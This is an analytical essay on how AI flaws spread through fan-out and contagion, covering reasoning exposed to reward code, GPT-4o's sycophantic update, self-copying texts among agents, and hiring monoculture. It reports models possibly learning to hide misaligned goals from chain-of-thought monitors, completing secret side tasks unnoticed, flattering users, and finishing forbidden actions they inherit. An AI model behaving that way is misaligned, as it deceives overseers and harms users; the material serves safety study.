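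The flagged models spread much more widely through direct use, appearing in the code of 5,040 software projects. One of them, a small model for judging sentiment, appeared in 449. Only four of that model's 24 child models had been switched to a safer file format. This kind of flaw is in the file rather than the weights, so a developer can remove it by saving the same weights in a different format, but a flaw in behaviour cannot be fixed so simply.

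All these counts rely on developers to record where their models came from, and derived models tend to be less fully documented. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) found that a parent's documentation was about twice as long as its child's on average, and that about 30% of derived models had documentation with signs of automatic generation. Models from the same developer also count as unrelated if neither started from the other's checkpoint. Laufer and colleagues point out that two sizes of Qwen1.5, both made by the same company, count as separate families. Family trees therefore miss flaws that come from a company's training software.

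### When training software reads the model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), reading it can catch misbehaviour far more effectively than looking only at a model's actions and answers. For example, a model that is about to cheat on a programming test may write that it will copy in the expected result.

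This works only if training does not reward the model for hiding its reasoning. If the software that assigns rewards penalizes plans to cheat that appear in the reasoning, the model can raise its score either by not cheating or by cheating without writing about it. Companies therefore try to keep the reasoning away from that software.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), which assesses the risks of Claude Mythos Preview, discloses a technical error that let reward code see the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The error affected three kinds of task: operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The same error had affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it reached three models and, through them, every conversation they had.

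Anthropic doesn't know whether the error changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but considers some effect plausible. In one test, a model has to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Among attempts with long chains of thought, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. This is weak evidence about the error's effect, because Mythos Preview is also more capable, and its immediate predecessor, Opus 4.6, had the same error. When a shared pipeline introduces the same error into successive models, the older model is no longer a clean comparison for the newer one.

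In another, more reassuring test, Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase. The model did just as well, so the exact wording contained no hidden useful information. But a model could pass this test and still leave its worst intentions out of its reasoning.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points out that this was at least the second independent error of its kind at Anthropic. An earlier bug had exposed the chain of thought (CoT) in less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Opus 4's reasoning had also been exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to avoid doing so. Redwood thinks a modest audit would probably have caught the larger error.

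It also gives reasons not to exaggerate the harm. Anthropic's safety case for Mythos Preview did not rely much on reading the model's reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood suspects that Anthropic's models write down less of their thinking than OpenAI's, but that these accidents are not the main cause. He thinks a bigger cause may be that the models don't clearly separate their reasoning from their answers, so training on the answers affects both.

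The same article praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of training. OpenAI later found that it had made a similar mistake. Using a system it had built to detect such errors automatically, it scanned earlier training runs and found that some of the language models that graded attempts could see the reasoning. The error affected several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, for which these graders scored 1.5% of attempts.

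OpenAI shared a draft of its investigation with Redwood, which summarises and assesses the evidence in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. There were three main tests:

- OpenAI compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that couldn't, and found no easily measurable difference in the scores they gave.
- It measured how much a monitor could learn from the models' reasoning, and this stayed fairly constant during the affected stages of training. For GPT-5.4 Instant, it also repeated the training, which gave the clean comparison that Anthropic lacked. It did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.
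- It deliberately rewarded certain features of the reasoning in separate experiments, to find out how much of this pressure it takes to change them. All but one of the experiments used more affected samples than any released model had, and the amounts tested did not produce the changes it was looking for.

Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI that the error was unlikely to have done substantial damage. It estimated that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about releasing the models. Its main objection was that the tests could miss a rare but important change. Suppose a model mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marks down only those. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the share of all attempts with this penalty would be

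1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015%

The model could learn never to mention that wish again, yet the average score would hardly change, and a general measure of how informative the reasoning is might not change either.

Even 1.5% of a run can add up to a lot of training. Redwood supposes that the run included ten trillion tokens and that access to the reasoning changed 1% of the affected grades without OpenAI noticing. That would be 10 trillion × 1.5% × 1%, or 1.5 billion tokens of training under the wrong incentive. OpenAI's separate experiments only partly address this concern, because they tested other features of the reasoning, such as how confident it sounded, and different features may change at different speeds.

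Redwood estimated about a 3% chance that the error had taught the models to hide misaligned goals, or something similarly worrying. Even then, it expected most attempts to do serious damage to be visible in the model's reasoning. The greater loss would be of evidence that the model had such goals at all. Redwood also accepted some of OpenAI's statements on trust, and noted that the published evidence would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of choosing it selectively.

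Fixing the bug may not end its effects. OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of old ones, and Anthropic did the same early in the training of Mythos Preview, so later models could learn a habit of leaving things out from earlier ones. Redwood thinks this transfer, along with the effects of training on answers, could matter more than the accidental grading.

### One update for all of ChatGPT

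A flaw can also reach a huge number of people when a company replaces the model behind a popular product. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished the rollout on April 25 and began to withdraw the update on April 28.

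According to OpenAI's post-mortem, the update combined several changes that had each looked helpful. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The update then did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users in small trials seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and launched the update based on the positive results. The user trials were a poor safeguard against sycophancy because people often enjoy flattery, and user approval had helped cause the problem in the first place.

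A larger trial of the same kind would have measured the same approval more precisely, though larger trials do help detect rare harms. If the update led one user in 10,000 to make a bad decision, a trial with 10,000 users would produce about one case, which OpenAI could easily have missed or put down to chance. The same rate among 500 million users would produce 50,000 cases.

The GPT-4o update's wide reach also helped expose it, because many users complained within days. Users would not have noticed the reasoning errors at Anthropic and OpenAI, and each error affected several models before the company found it. OpenAI could also undo the GPT-4o update for everyone in about a day, because ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's servers and users had no copies of the model.

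## Can epidemic models predict how far an error spreads?

Users of the sycophantic GPT-4o didn't pass its flaw on to each other, so a single multiplication is enough to estimate its reach. But when agents read each other's messages and files, each affected agent can affect others. Epidemiologists have modelled this kind of growth in diseases since the 1920s, and several groups have now applied their methods to AI.

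### From one affected context to the next

Wu and colleagues, who work at the Chinese technology company Tencent, sort contexts into four states:

- Susceptible: the context has not met the error.
- Exposed: it has received the error but has not acted on it or repeated it.
- Affected: it acts on the error or repeats it, and can pass it on.
- Recovered: it has corrected the error, or someone has reset it or cut it off.

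Suppose an affected context hands material to others λ times an hour and recovers at a rate of γ per hour, so that it stays affected for 1/γ hours on average. It then makes d = λ/γ handoffs while it is affected. If each handoff leads to adoption with probability q, the reproduction number is

R = d × q

This has the same form as A = F × q, but it applies again in every round of copying. One affected context leads to R others on average, those lead to R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total is

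1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

If each context hands off to four others and each recipient adopts an error with probability 0.2, R is 0.8 and an error affects five contexts on average, including the first. Most cascades are smaller than that, but a few large ones raise the average. In 41% of cases (0.8⁴), none of the first four recipients adopts the error, so it affects only the first context.

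If q is 0.3 instead, R is 1.2 and the sum has no limit. The error may still die out early by luck. Call the chance of that s. For the error to die out, each of the four handoffs must either fail, which has a 70% chance, or start a branch that later dies out itself:

s = (0.7 + 0.3s)⁴

The solution is about 0.6, so the error has a 40% chance of spreading until it starts to run out of susceptible contexts.

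Near R = 1, a small mistake in estimating q changes the forecast a lot. The average cascade is 5 contexts at q = 0.2 and 25 at q = 0.24. The same sensitivity makes it worthwhile to reduce q. Halving the rate at which errors arise halves the number of affected contexts, whereas halving q from 0.2 to 0.1 shrinks the average cascade by two-thirds, from 5 contexts to 1.7.

The effects of fan-out and contagion multiply. If the retailer's refund note misleads 600 assistants directly, and each of them starts a chain with an R of 0.5, the expected total is 600 / (1 − 0.5), or 1,200 misled assistants.

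### Groups that behave differently

A single R is hard to calculate when contexts differ in how much they share or how readily they accept information. Wu and colleagues therefore use a matrix, a table showing how many contexts of each type an affected context of a given type affects on average. R is then the matrix's largest eigenvalue, the factor by which the number of affected contexts grows each round once the mix of types is stable.

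Suppose the retailer has chat assistants and reporting agents. Each affected chat assistant affects 0.5 reporting agents on average, each affected reporting agent affects 3 chat assistants, and neither type affects its own kind. The number of affected contexts grows by a factor of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 every two rounds, so R is √1.5, or about 1.22. If the retailer tested its chat assistants in isolation, it would find no spread.

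The matrix also gives cascade sizes when R is below 1. If each affected reporting agent affected only one chat assistant, R would be 0.71. An error would then affect an average of 3 contexts if it started in a chat assistant, or 4 if it started in a reporting agent.

*Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (Wang, 2026) applies the same structure to training data, where models add generated text to document collections and those collections contaminate the models that train on them. Wang puts R at 2.62 in the main scenario, 1.10 in an optimistic one and 6.63 in a pessimistic one. Wang calls the results illustrative, and the range is wide because the inputs are largely guesses. For example, Wang calculates the rate at which people remove generated text by multiplying the accuracy of detectors by a rough estimate of how many platforms use them.

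### How readily agents adopt an error

To estimate q for unsafe behaviour, Wu and colleagues built 20 scenarios from jobs such as releasing software and handling refunds, each with one forbidden action. They tested every agent with normal tasks, direct requests for the forbidden action, and half-finished jobs in which another model had chosen the forbidden action but not yet carried it out. The only new instruction in the half-finished jobs was "Continue".

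| Model | Harm on normal tasks | Harm after a direct request | Harm after inheriting the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

An agent that almost never starts harmful work may therefore still finish harmful work that someone else started. Refusing a direct request does not reliably show that an agent will resist the same goal in another form. GLM-5.3 was nearly three times as likely to cause harm when the goal was presented as work already in progress as when it was requested directly.

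The outcome also depended on what the agent inherited. In 60 runs, the researchers cut the job off at a quarter, a half or three-quarters of its length. DeepSeek never took the forbidden action in these runs, but it didn't correct the job either. Twenty-two runs timed out and 38 ended with the task unresolved. In the epidemic model's terms, these agents were exposed but had not recovered, and a study that counted only harm would have misclassified them as resistant.

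The experiment did not measure R, because it covered only one handoff and no agent had a chance to pass the behaviour on. It ran each scenario once per condition. Zero harmful runs in 20 is compatible with a true rate as high as 14%, so the experiment can't show how often such behaviour starts by itself. The inherited jobs also came from a Qwen model modified to refuse less, and natural failures may be less persuasive.

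Wu and colleagues also checked whether supposedly isolated runs could communicate. Under one coding agent's default settings, a program in one container could read data from another. This shows a possible path but not how often agents use it, so d remains unknown. If the receiving agent adopted the error in 40% of handoffs, R would exceed 1 once affected agents made more than 2.5 handoffs each on average.

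In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) followed longer chains of transmission, using texts that persuade an agent to adopt an idea or take an action, and then to persuade others. In one set-up, agents met in pairs, exchanged messages and then forgot the conversation except for what they had saved in files. Affected agents passed on the text in 55% of meetings if they had saved it in a file that loads with their standing instructions, but in only 17% if they had saved it elsewhere, mostly because they did not bring the subject up again. Since 88% of affected agents used the instructions file, the overall rate was about 50%. At that rate, a text would tend to spread if each affected agent met more than two others.

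For texts that asked for an action, the rate dropped slightly after the first meeting and then stayed nearly constant, as the simple model assumes. Texts that promoted an ideology often changed as they spread. One began as a claim that agents depend on American technology and ended as a note about their dependence on Linux. It spread as well as before but had lost most of the original idea. Harm per context can therefore fall even when R stays constant.

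q also varied enormously between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never passed the texts on, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A short warning in an agent's instructions made it almost completely immune. When the researchers built a copy of Moltbook, a social network for agents, the texts failed to spread through its posts. They also looked at activity on the real Moltbook and found several attempts but no evidence of very successful spread.

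### Measured spread among 30 assistants

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) comes closest to measuring R directly. The researchers simulated groups of 30 people, each with a personal assistant that had a private memory. The assistants could not message each other and read or wrote files only when their users asked. Users passed the files around. Each run began with three files containing a text designed to copy itself, and the researchers traced which assistant passed it to which. They ran three groups with each of four models, for 12 runs in all.

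Each assistant affected in the first 15 time steps went on to affect 1.3 to 2.1 others on average, depending on the model. This average, R, later fell below 1 as fewer susceptible assistants remained.

These figures allow a rough check of whether early R predicts the final extent. In the standard model, if a share z of assistants is eventually affected and each affects R others when everyone is susceptible, a susceptible assistant escapes with probability e^(−Rz). Treating 3 of the 30 assistants as affected from the start gives

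z = 1 − 0.9 × e^(−Rz)

| Model | Early R | Predicted share affected | Observed share, by run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.32 | 58% | 60–80% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.57 | 70% | 90–100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.59 | 71% | 90–100% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 2.12 | 85% | 77–97% |

The formula's estimate is roughly right for Kimi, a little low for Luna and much too low for the other two. The formula also wrongly predicts that the text would spread furthest with Kimi. Kimi's early R is based on 25 assistants, one of which affected 19 others. Without that one, R would be about 1.4.

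The low predictions probably have two causes. Some assistants were already affected while the researchers measured early R, so the measured value understates R in a fully susceptible group. The standard model also assumes that affected assistants recover, but in related tests they kept the text in memory for as long as the researchers followed them, so they could keep passing it to others until the run ended.

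The number of affected assistants also rose steadily, by about one every two time steps, instead of accelerating, because assistants seldom came across an affected file. In smaller simulations, when unaffected assistants read an affected file, they adopted the text 69% to 100% of the time, but only 18% to 55% of their reads were of such files.

The basic model can also overestimate spread. *Integrating Persuasion Theory into the Epidemiological Modelling of Health Misinformation Spread* (2026) criticises it for predicting that nearly everyone will encounter a false claim once R exceeds 1, when misinformation among people often spreads slowly and incompletely. Ordinary AI mistakes, such as a wrong refund period, may spread in a similar way, because nobody tunes them for each model as *Share-Borne AI Virus* did with its text.

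### Superspreaders

The text spread unevenly, which averages don't show. Of the affected assistants, 53% affected no others, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of transmissions. This is only partly because assistants reached late in a run had little time to affect others. Among those affected by step 30, 43% still affected no others and the top 20% caused 62% of transmissions. In one DeepSeek run, a single file directly affected 14 assistants over 41 time steps. Those 14 and the assistants they went on to affect made up 22 of the run's 30 cases.

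Epidemiologists call this superspreading and measure it with a dispersion parameter, k. A low k means a few cases cause most of the transmission. *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* put k at about 0.1 for COVID-19, which implies that around 10% of infected people caused 80% of later infections. A review cited in *Quantifying individual-level heterogeneity in infectiousness and susceptibility through household studies* gives a range of 1% to 38% for that share of people. *Lockdowns exert selection pressure on overdispersion of SARS-CoV-2 variants* reports a k of 0.16 for SARS and 0.26 for MERS.

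The simulated assistants had a k of 0.79 overall, so spread was less concentrated among them than in these diseases. Kimi's k was 0.37. Luna had no superspreaders, since none of its assistants affected more than three others. But an assistant in a group of 30 can affect at most 29 others, while a file in a large company could have thousands of readers.

Superspreading changes the forecast even if R stays the same. *Quantifying superspreading for COVID-19 using Poisson mixture distributions* points out that it affects the chance of an epidemic, and that large outbreaks can happen with an R below 1. In the earlier example, R was 1.2 and every context made four handoffs. If one context in ten instead makes 40 handoffs and the rest make none, R is still 0.1 × 40 × 0.3 = 1.2, but the chance of wide spread falls from 40% to about 3%. It falls because nine errors in ten now start in a context that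 passes nothing on, while the remaining one starts in a hub and affects 12 others on average in the first round.

### Protecting the best-connected nodes

If a few hubs do most of the spreading, protecting them should achieve more than protecting the same number of contexts at random. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Immunization of complex networks*, worked out when this is true. In their model, an infection spreads along the links between nodes, and a node that recovers can catch it again. The infection persists if its spreading rate along each link, relative to the recovery rate, is above

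(average number of links) / (average of the squared number of links)

The square appears because a node with many links is more likely to catch the infection and can pass it to more neighbours.

Suppose 99% of agents have 4 links and 1% have 400. The average number of links is about 8 and the average of the squared numbers is about 1,616, so the threshold is about 0.5%. If all the agents had 8 links, it would be 12.5%. Protecting the agents with 400 links leaves no agent with more than 4, which raises the threshold to at least 25%. Protecting a random 1% of agents would hardly change the threshold.

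In simulations of a network with hubs, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani found that they could end the infection by protecting about 16% of the nodes if they chose the best-connected ones. If they chose at random, they would have had to protect almost all of them. On a real map of part of the internet, protecting a random quarter of the nodes cut the infection by less than half. In a network where all nodes had similar numbers of links, they needed to protect about 38% to end the infection, and choosing the best-connected ones gave no advantage.

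Finding the hubs normally requires a map of the network. *Epidemic dynamics on complex networks* describes a method, devised by Cohen and colleagues, that works without one by picking nodes at random and protecting a random neighbour of each. This tends to reach hubs because, in the example above, about half of all links lead to a hub, even though only one agent in a hundred is one. Where a map is available, *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) recommends considering not only how many links a node has but also whether it lies on many of the shortest paths between others. Such a node may have few links but connect two departments that are otherwise unconnected.

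Hubs matter less if they don't transmit more than other nodes. *Behaviors of susceptible-infected epidemics on scale-free networks with identical infectivity* simulated a network in which every infected node could infect the same number of others, regardless of how many links it had. Protecting the hubs slowed the spread only slightly. A hub may also transmit more without catching more. *The counterintuitive implications of superspreading diseases* notes that superspreaders are not always "super-receivers". In the file-sharing simulations, among assistants with similar amounts of activity, 93% of the well-connected ones and 92% of the others were eventually affected. The difference between transmitting and catching is more extreme for a company handbook that thousands of agents read but only two people can edit. The threshold formula would overstate its danger because the formula assumes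 that links carry infection both ways.

There is still only weak evidence that an AI system's network predicts how far an outbreak spreads. In the 36 smaller simulated groups in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, measures such as group size and number of links had almost no correlation with how far the text spread, at least when the four models were pooled.

### Can useful information spread if errors cannot?

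Cutting links between agents stops errors from spreading, but it also stops useful information. In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) asked whether a network can have enough links for agents to learn from each other but few enough to contain errors.

In the model, each agent takes a majority vote among its own answer and its neighbours' answers. If every answer is independently right 65% of the time, an agent needs at least 16 neighbours for the majority to be right 90% of the time. While an agent is affected by an error, it is assumed to expose each neighbour to that error 0.12 times on average. With n neighbours, R is 0.12 × n × q, so it stays below 1 only if n is less than 1 / (0.12 × q).

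| Adoption probability | Neighbours needed for accuracy | Limit for containing errors | Is there a workable number? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 16 | 50 | Yes, any from 16 up |
| 1/3 | 16 | 25 | Yes, 16 to 24 |
| 2/3 | 16 | 12.5 | No |

Agents that accept errors too readily therefore can't achieve both. The minimum of 16 also holds only if the answers are independent. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so they may need many more neighbours to reach 90%, or may never reach it.

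The upper limit disappears if agents have a fixed amount of communication to divide among their neighbours. An agent with twice as many neighbours then exposes each of them half as often, so R does not depend on the number of links. This could apply to an agent that writes to each colleague separately and can send only a limited number of messages, but not to a shared file, because an extra reader doesn't reduce the others' exposure.

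Niu and colleagues tested part of this with six copies of grok-4.3. They gave one copy a false claim and let it reach two, four or five neighbours. In the first round, the claim affected an average of 0.67, 1.33 and 1.67 neighbours, exactly a third of those exposed. The agents had instructions about how reliable each source was and followed them in all 420 decisions, so the experiment confirms the arithmetic but cannot show how readily the model accepts false claims. With five neighbours, the number affected in the first round was well above 1, but the claim spread no further because all the other agents had already seen it and decided whether to accept it. In a small team, an R above 1 in the first round can therefore be a poor guide to how far an error finally spreads.

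### Where the comparison with disease fails

Copies of one AI model tend to accept or reject the same things, which breaks the epidemic model's assumption that handoffs succeed or fail independently. Suppose q averages 0.2 because all copies accept the same one error in five and reject the rest. With four handoffs per context, the average R is still 0.8 and the formula predicts five affected contexts. But each accepted error would have an R of 4 and reach nearly every context, so in a population of 1,000, the average across all errors would be about 200. Real models are less uniform than this, but an average R below 1 could still falsely reassure a company that runs one model everywhere.

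Common causes complicate the evidence from the Hugging Face attack, and they can also lead an investigator to count independent mistakes as transmissions and overestimate R. Comparing suspected transmission with ordinary disagreement helps. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studied debates among agents running on Llama 3.3, an older model. Agents that disagreed with a peer switched to its answer 39% to 54% of the time when the peer did not have the misinformation, and 22% to 34% of the time when the peer was misinformed and its answer was wrong. The second rate could look like contagion on its own, but the misinformation did not make an answer more persuasive and may have made it less so.

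Simple models also misrepresent repeated exposure. The model in *From Spark to Fire* treats each affected neighbour as an independent chance of adoption. If the chance per exposure, q, is 0.2, three exposures give a 49% chance of adoption (1 − 0.8³). But one Luna assistant read six affected versions of files and never adopted the text. If each read had independently carried Luna's average adoption rate of 69%, the chance of that would be about one in a thousand. An agent that rejects something once is probably more likely to reject it again. In a shared memory, repetition can instead make an agent more likely to accept an error, because a second copy of a wrong note looks like confirmation.

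Stored files make it hard to say when an assistant has stopped spreading an error. A person who recovers from measles no longer infects anyone, but an assistant's files stay in circulation after someone corrects the assistant. If three people a week open one of those files for a year, the assistant has made 156 handoffs, however briefly it was affected. In one file-sharing run, a chain of transmission stopped for 23 time steps and then affected five more assistants. In another, the first assistant to read a seeded file resisted it, but three others read the file later, and they and the assistants downstream of them made up 25 of the run's 28 cases. Clearing an assistant's memory doesn't end such an outbreak, because the next file it reads can affect it again.

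Recovery also gives no lasting immunity. An agent that corrects an error in one conversation may have forgotten it by the next. An error with an R above 1 can then persist indefinitely at a steady level. Each affected context must on average replace itself with exactly one other, so R × (1 − z) = 1, where z is the share affected, and therefore

z = 1 − 1/R

With an R of 1.2, about 17% of contexts would be affected at any time. Unlike doctors, however, defenders of AI systems can add a warning to every agent's instructions in minutes. Some warned agents in *Mind Viruses* even persuaded affected agents to remove the text from their files.

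The largest obstacle to prediction is that nobody has published the necessary measurements from a real deployment. Calculating R requires the number of handoffs, the adoption probability and the recovery time for the same system, and Wu and colleagues say they could not measure handoffs or recovery time. The Hugging Face attack, which helped prompt their work, doesn't provide those measurements either. Even with good data, one R for a whole system might be misleading. When Wang gave a fifth of the simulated models ten times as much traffic as the rest, the share of variation that the standard equations explained fell from about 97% to 29%.

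Epidemic models fit best where contexts affected by an error produce new copies of it that other contexts read, as in teams of agents, memories that agents both read and write, and files that pass between assistants. In these cases, researchers can at least use the models to work out which quantities to measure and roughly how much a change in each would matter. The models fit training data less well, because developers decide what each new model learns from and may take months to train it.

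Epidemic models fit poorly when one source sends the same flaw to everyone, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic GPT-4o. R was 0 in that case, so the cascade formula gives a total of 1 / (1 − 0) = 1 for each affected conversation. All the spread happened in the release, so F and q determined how many people the flaw affected.

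## Does fan-out unite different AI failures, or only enlarge them?

A faulty mix of rewards caused GPT-4o's flattery, and a misread policy page caused a wrong refund note. The same multiplication gives the reach of both, so perhaps fan-out is what large AI failures have in common.

The strongest form of the claim is that false statements, bias, unsafe goals and security faults have different causes, but a single instance of any of them usually does limited harm. For example, one chatbot might misstate a policy, one screening tool might mark down good applicants, one model might learn to leave its plans out of its reasoning, or one checkpoint might contain a backdoor. On this view, each error causes large-scale harm only when it is copied into many contexts. If so, a developer could prevent most large harms by limiting how widely errors are copied, without predicting which kind will come next.

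The claim implies that large failures come from copying, that severe failures have a wide reach, and that less sharing means less harm. All three have exceptions.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, took multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they looked only at questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

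| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Shared origins explain some of this. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, models with the same architecture agreed about 8 percentage points more often, and models from the same company about 7 points more. But more accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two average ones. The models all date from mid-2025 or earlier, so if the pattern still holds, today's stronger models may share even more mistakes.

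Two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the roughly 3,100 questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between the two models, but agreement that close suggests they are linked. Some agreement between models that looks coincidental may therefore come from unrecorded copying.

Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose 75% of the models that miss a question fall for the same trap, and the rest split evenly between the other two wrong answers. Two models that err independently will then agree

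0.75² + 2 × 0.125² ≈ 59%

of the time, which is nearly the Helm figure.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed both leaderboards with a baseline that accounts for the difficulty of each question and answer option. Most of the excess agreement on Helm disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative. On Hugging Face, some excess agreement remained, and the models fell into groups that matched their developers and families better than their skills.

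The new baseline has the opposite weakness. It estimates difficulty from the models' own answers, so if every model has the same blind spot, the questions that expose it just look hard. Jo and colleagues found almost no excess agreement when they analysed OpenAI's models alone, but excess agreement appeared once they added other companies' models. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement. How much models agree "beyond chance" therefore depends on the choice of baseline, and the same uncertainty applies to the 141 test situations in which 14 AI systems all chose the wrong action.

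Neither explanation supports the unifying claim much. A misleading question can lead models to the same mistake without any copying. If the models learned the mistake from the same web pages, fan-out occurred, but through a huge body of text that nobody can now search for the cause.

Sharing a component doesn't reliably produce shared failures. *Picking on the Same Person* tested its component-sharing hypothesis that systems built on the same data or models will treat the same people badly. Sharing training data consistently made outcomes more alike, but sharing a pretrained model had mixed effects.

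### The same people, rejected again

Correlated errors matter a great deal in hiring because an applicant whom one employer wrongly rejects can normally try another. Kim and colleagues had 20 language models score real CVs against job descriptions, then simulated employers that each interview their top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose at random, 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. If all the employers used the same model for the same job, they would interview the same people and 75% would get none. Some of those left out may have been unsuited to the job.

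*Monoculture or Multiplicity* set this worry against the opposite one, that equally accurate models disagree so much that a person's outcome depends on which model an employer happens to use. It compared 50 language models on six prediction tasks, using four versions of the prompt. The models were similar, but they rarely all rejected the same person. Changing the prompt also made a single model's predictions vary somewhat.

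*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 4.2 million real applications to 156 employers that used the same vendor, pymetrics, between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks and planning ability. A small model for each job, not a language model, then either recommended each applicant or did not.

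Among people who applied for four jobs, 10% received no recommendation, and among those who applied for ten, 4% received none. The average rejection rate was 41.8%. If that rate applied independently to every application, 3% of people would be rejected for all four jobs and about 1 in 6,000 would be rejected for all ten. The jobs these people chose may have had higher rejection rates, but Bommasani and colleagues also found more repeated rejection than chance would produce when they used each job's actual rate.

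Much of this is fan-out in the strict sense, but it is the applicant's game record that spreads. Pymetrics reused that record for every application over the next 330 days, so one poor performance could count against someone at several companies. Few applicants faced exactly the same model at two employers.

It is less clear how much of the repeated rejection was unfair. Bommasani and colleagues compared their results with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large US companies, where rejections looked independent. But that experiment made its applicants similarly appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so even recruiters working separately would reject some of them repeatedly.

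The data also show whether errors fall on the same people, which the amplification factor A does not measure. Ten rejections of one person and ten rejections spread over ten people both count as ten affected contexts. But the ten people can mostly find work elsewhere, while the one person may stay unemployed and eventually stop looking. When copying concentrates errors on the same people, it changes the kind of harm as well as increasing the amount.

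Critics of the concern about algorithmic monoculture reply that a shared algorithm doesn't reduce the number of jobs. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that if 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people will be left without work whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. Using different algorithms also doesn't guarantee that different people are left out each time. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. The firms hire A and C. If both rankings reverse the next year, they hire C and A, and B is still out of work.

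In a simulated market with 30 jobs and 60 applicants, Kim and colleagues found that successful applicants got jobs they liked better when all firms used one model, because they had many offers to choose from. Using one model also reduced the disadvantage of people who could send only a few applications. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to get a job when firms chose at random, but only twice as likely when they all used the same model.

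This is a good reply for hiring, where rejecting one applicant means another gets the job. But it doesn't apply to most of the errors in earlier sections. For example, when an assistant tells one customer the wrong refund period, no other customer gets a right answer as a result.

### A more accurate tool that gives worse results

A shared algorithm can do harm even when it works as intended. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each choose between ranking candidates independently and using the same, more accurate algorithm. Both may sensibly choose the algorithm and end up with worse employees than if both had ranked independently.

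Suppose two shops each want to hire one person from a large pool that contains two outstanding candidates, and they choose in random order. A recruiter has a 60% chance of spotting one of the two, each equally likely, and otherwise hires somebody ordinary. If each shop has its own recruiter, the first shop to choose has a 60% chance of an outstanding hire. The second has a 42% chance, since there is a 30% chance that the first shop has already taken the person its recruiter spots. Together they hire 1.02 outstanding people on average.

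Now suppose an algorithm spots an outstanding candidate 95% of the time, but recommends the same person to both shops and can't tell the remaining candidates apart. The first shop to hire nearly always gets someone outstanding, and the second has to hire someone ordinary. The average number of outstanding hires between them falls to 0.95. Yet neither shop gains by going back to its recruiter while the other keeps the algorithm. Its chance of an outstanding hire is 47.5% with the algorithm, averaged over hiring first and second, and about 46% with the recruiter.

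The loss from sharing an algorithm can be small or absent. It is about 4% in one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's cases, and sharing makes no difference under another standard model of ranking errors. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

Raghavan has since argued, with Hedden, that firms can avoid the loss by pooling their information. In their simulations, each firm had its own imperfect estimate of how good 1,000 candidates were. Firms made the worst hires when they all relied on a single estimate, better ones when each used its own, and the best when they all used the average of everyone's estimates. In the example of the two shops, the harm comes from losing the second recruiter's information, and a shared tool that included it would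 do better than either arrangement. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that firms could easily build such a tool, because somebody would still have to collect every recruiter's opinion.

They take another objection more seriously. If a shared system gives up on a good candidate after early bad luck, nobody may discover the mistake, whereas several separate systems would each give the candidate another chance. In their simulations, separate systems learned more than an ordinary shared one, although pooling the firms' initial information removed most of the difference.

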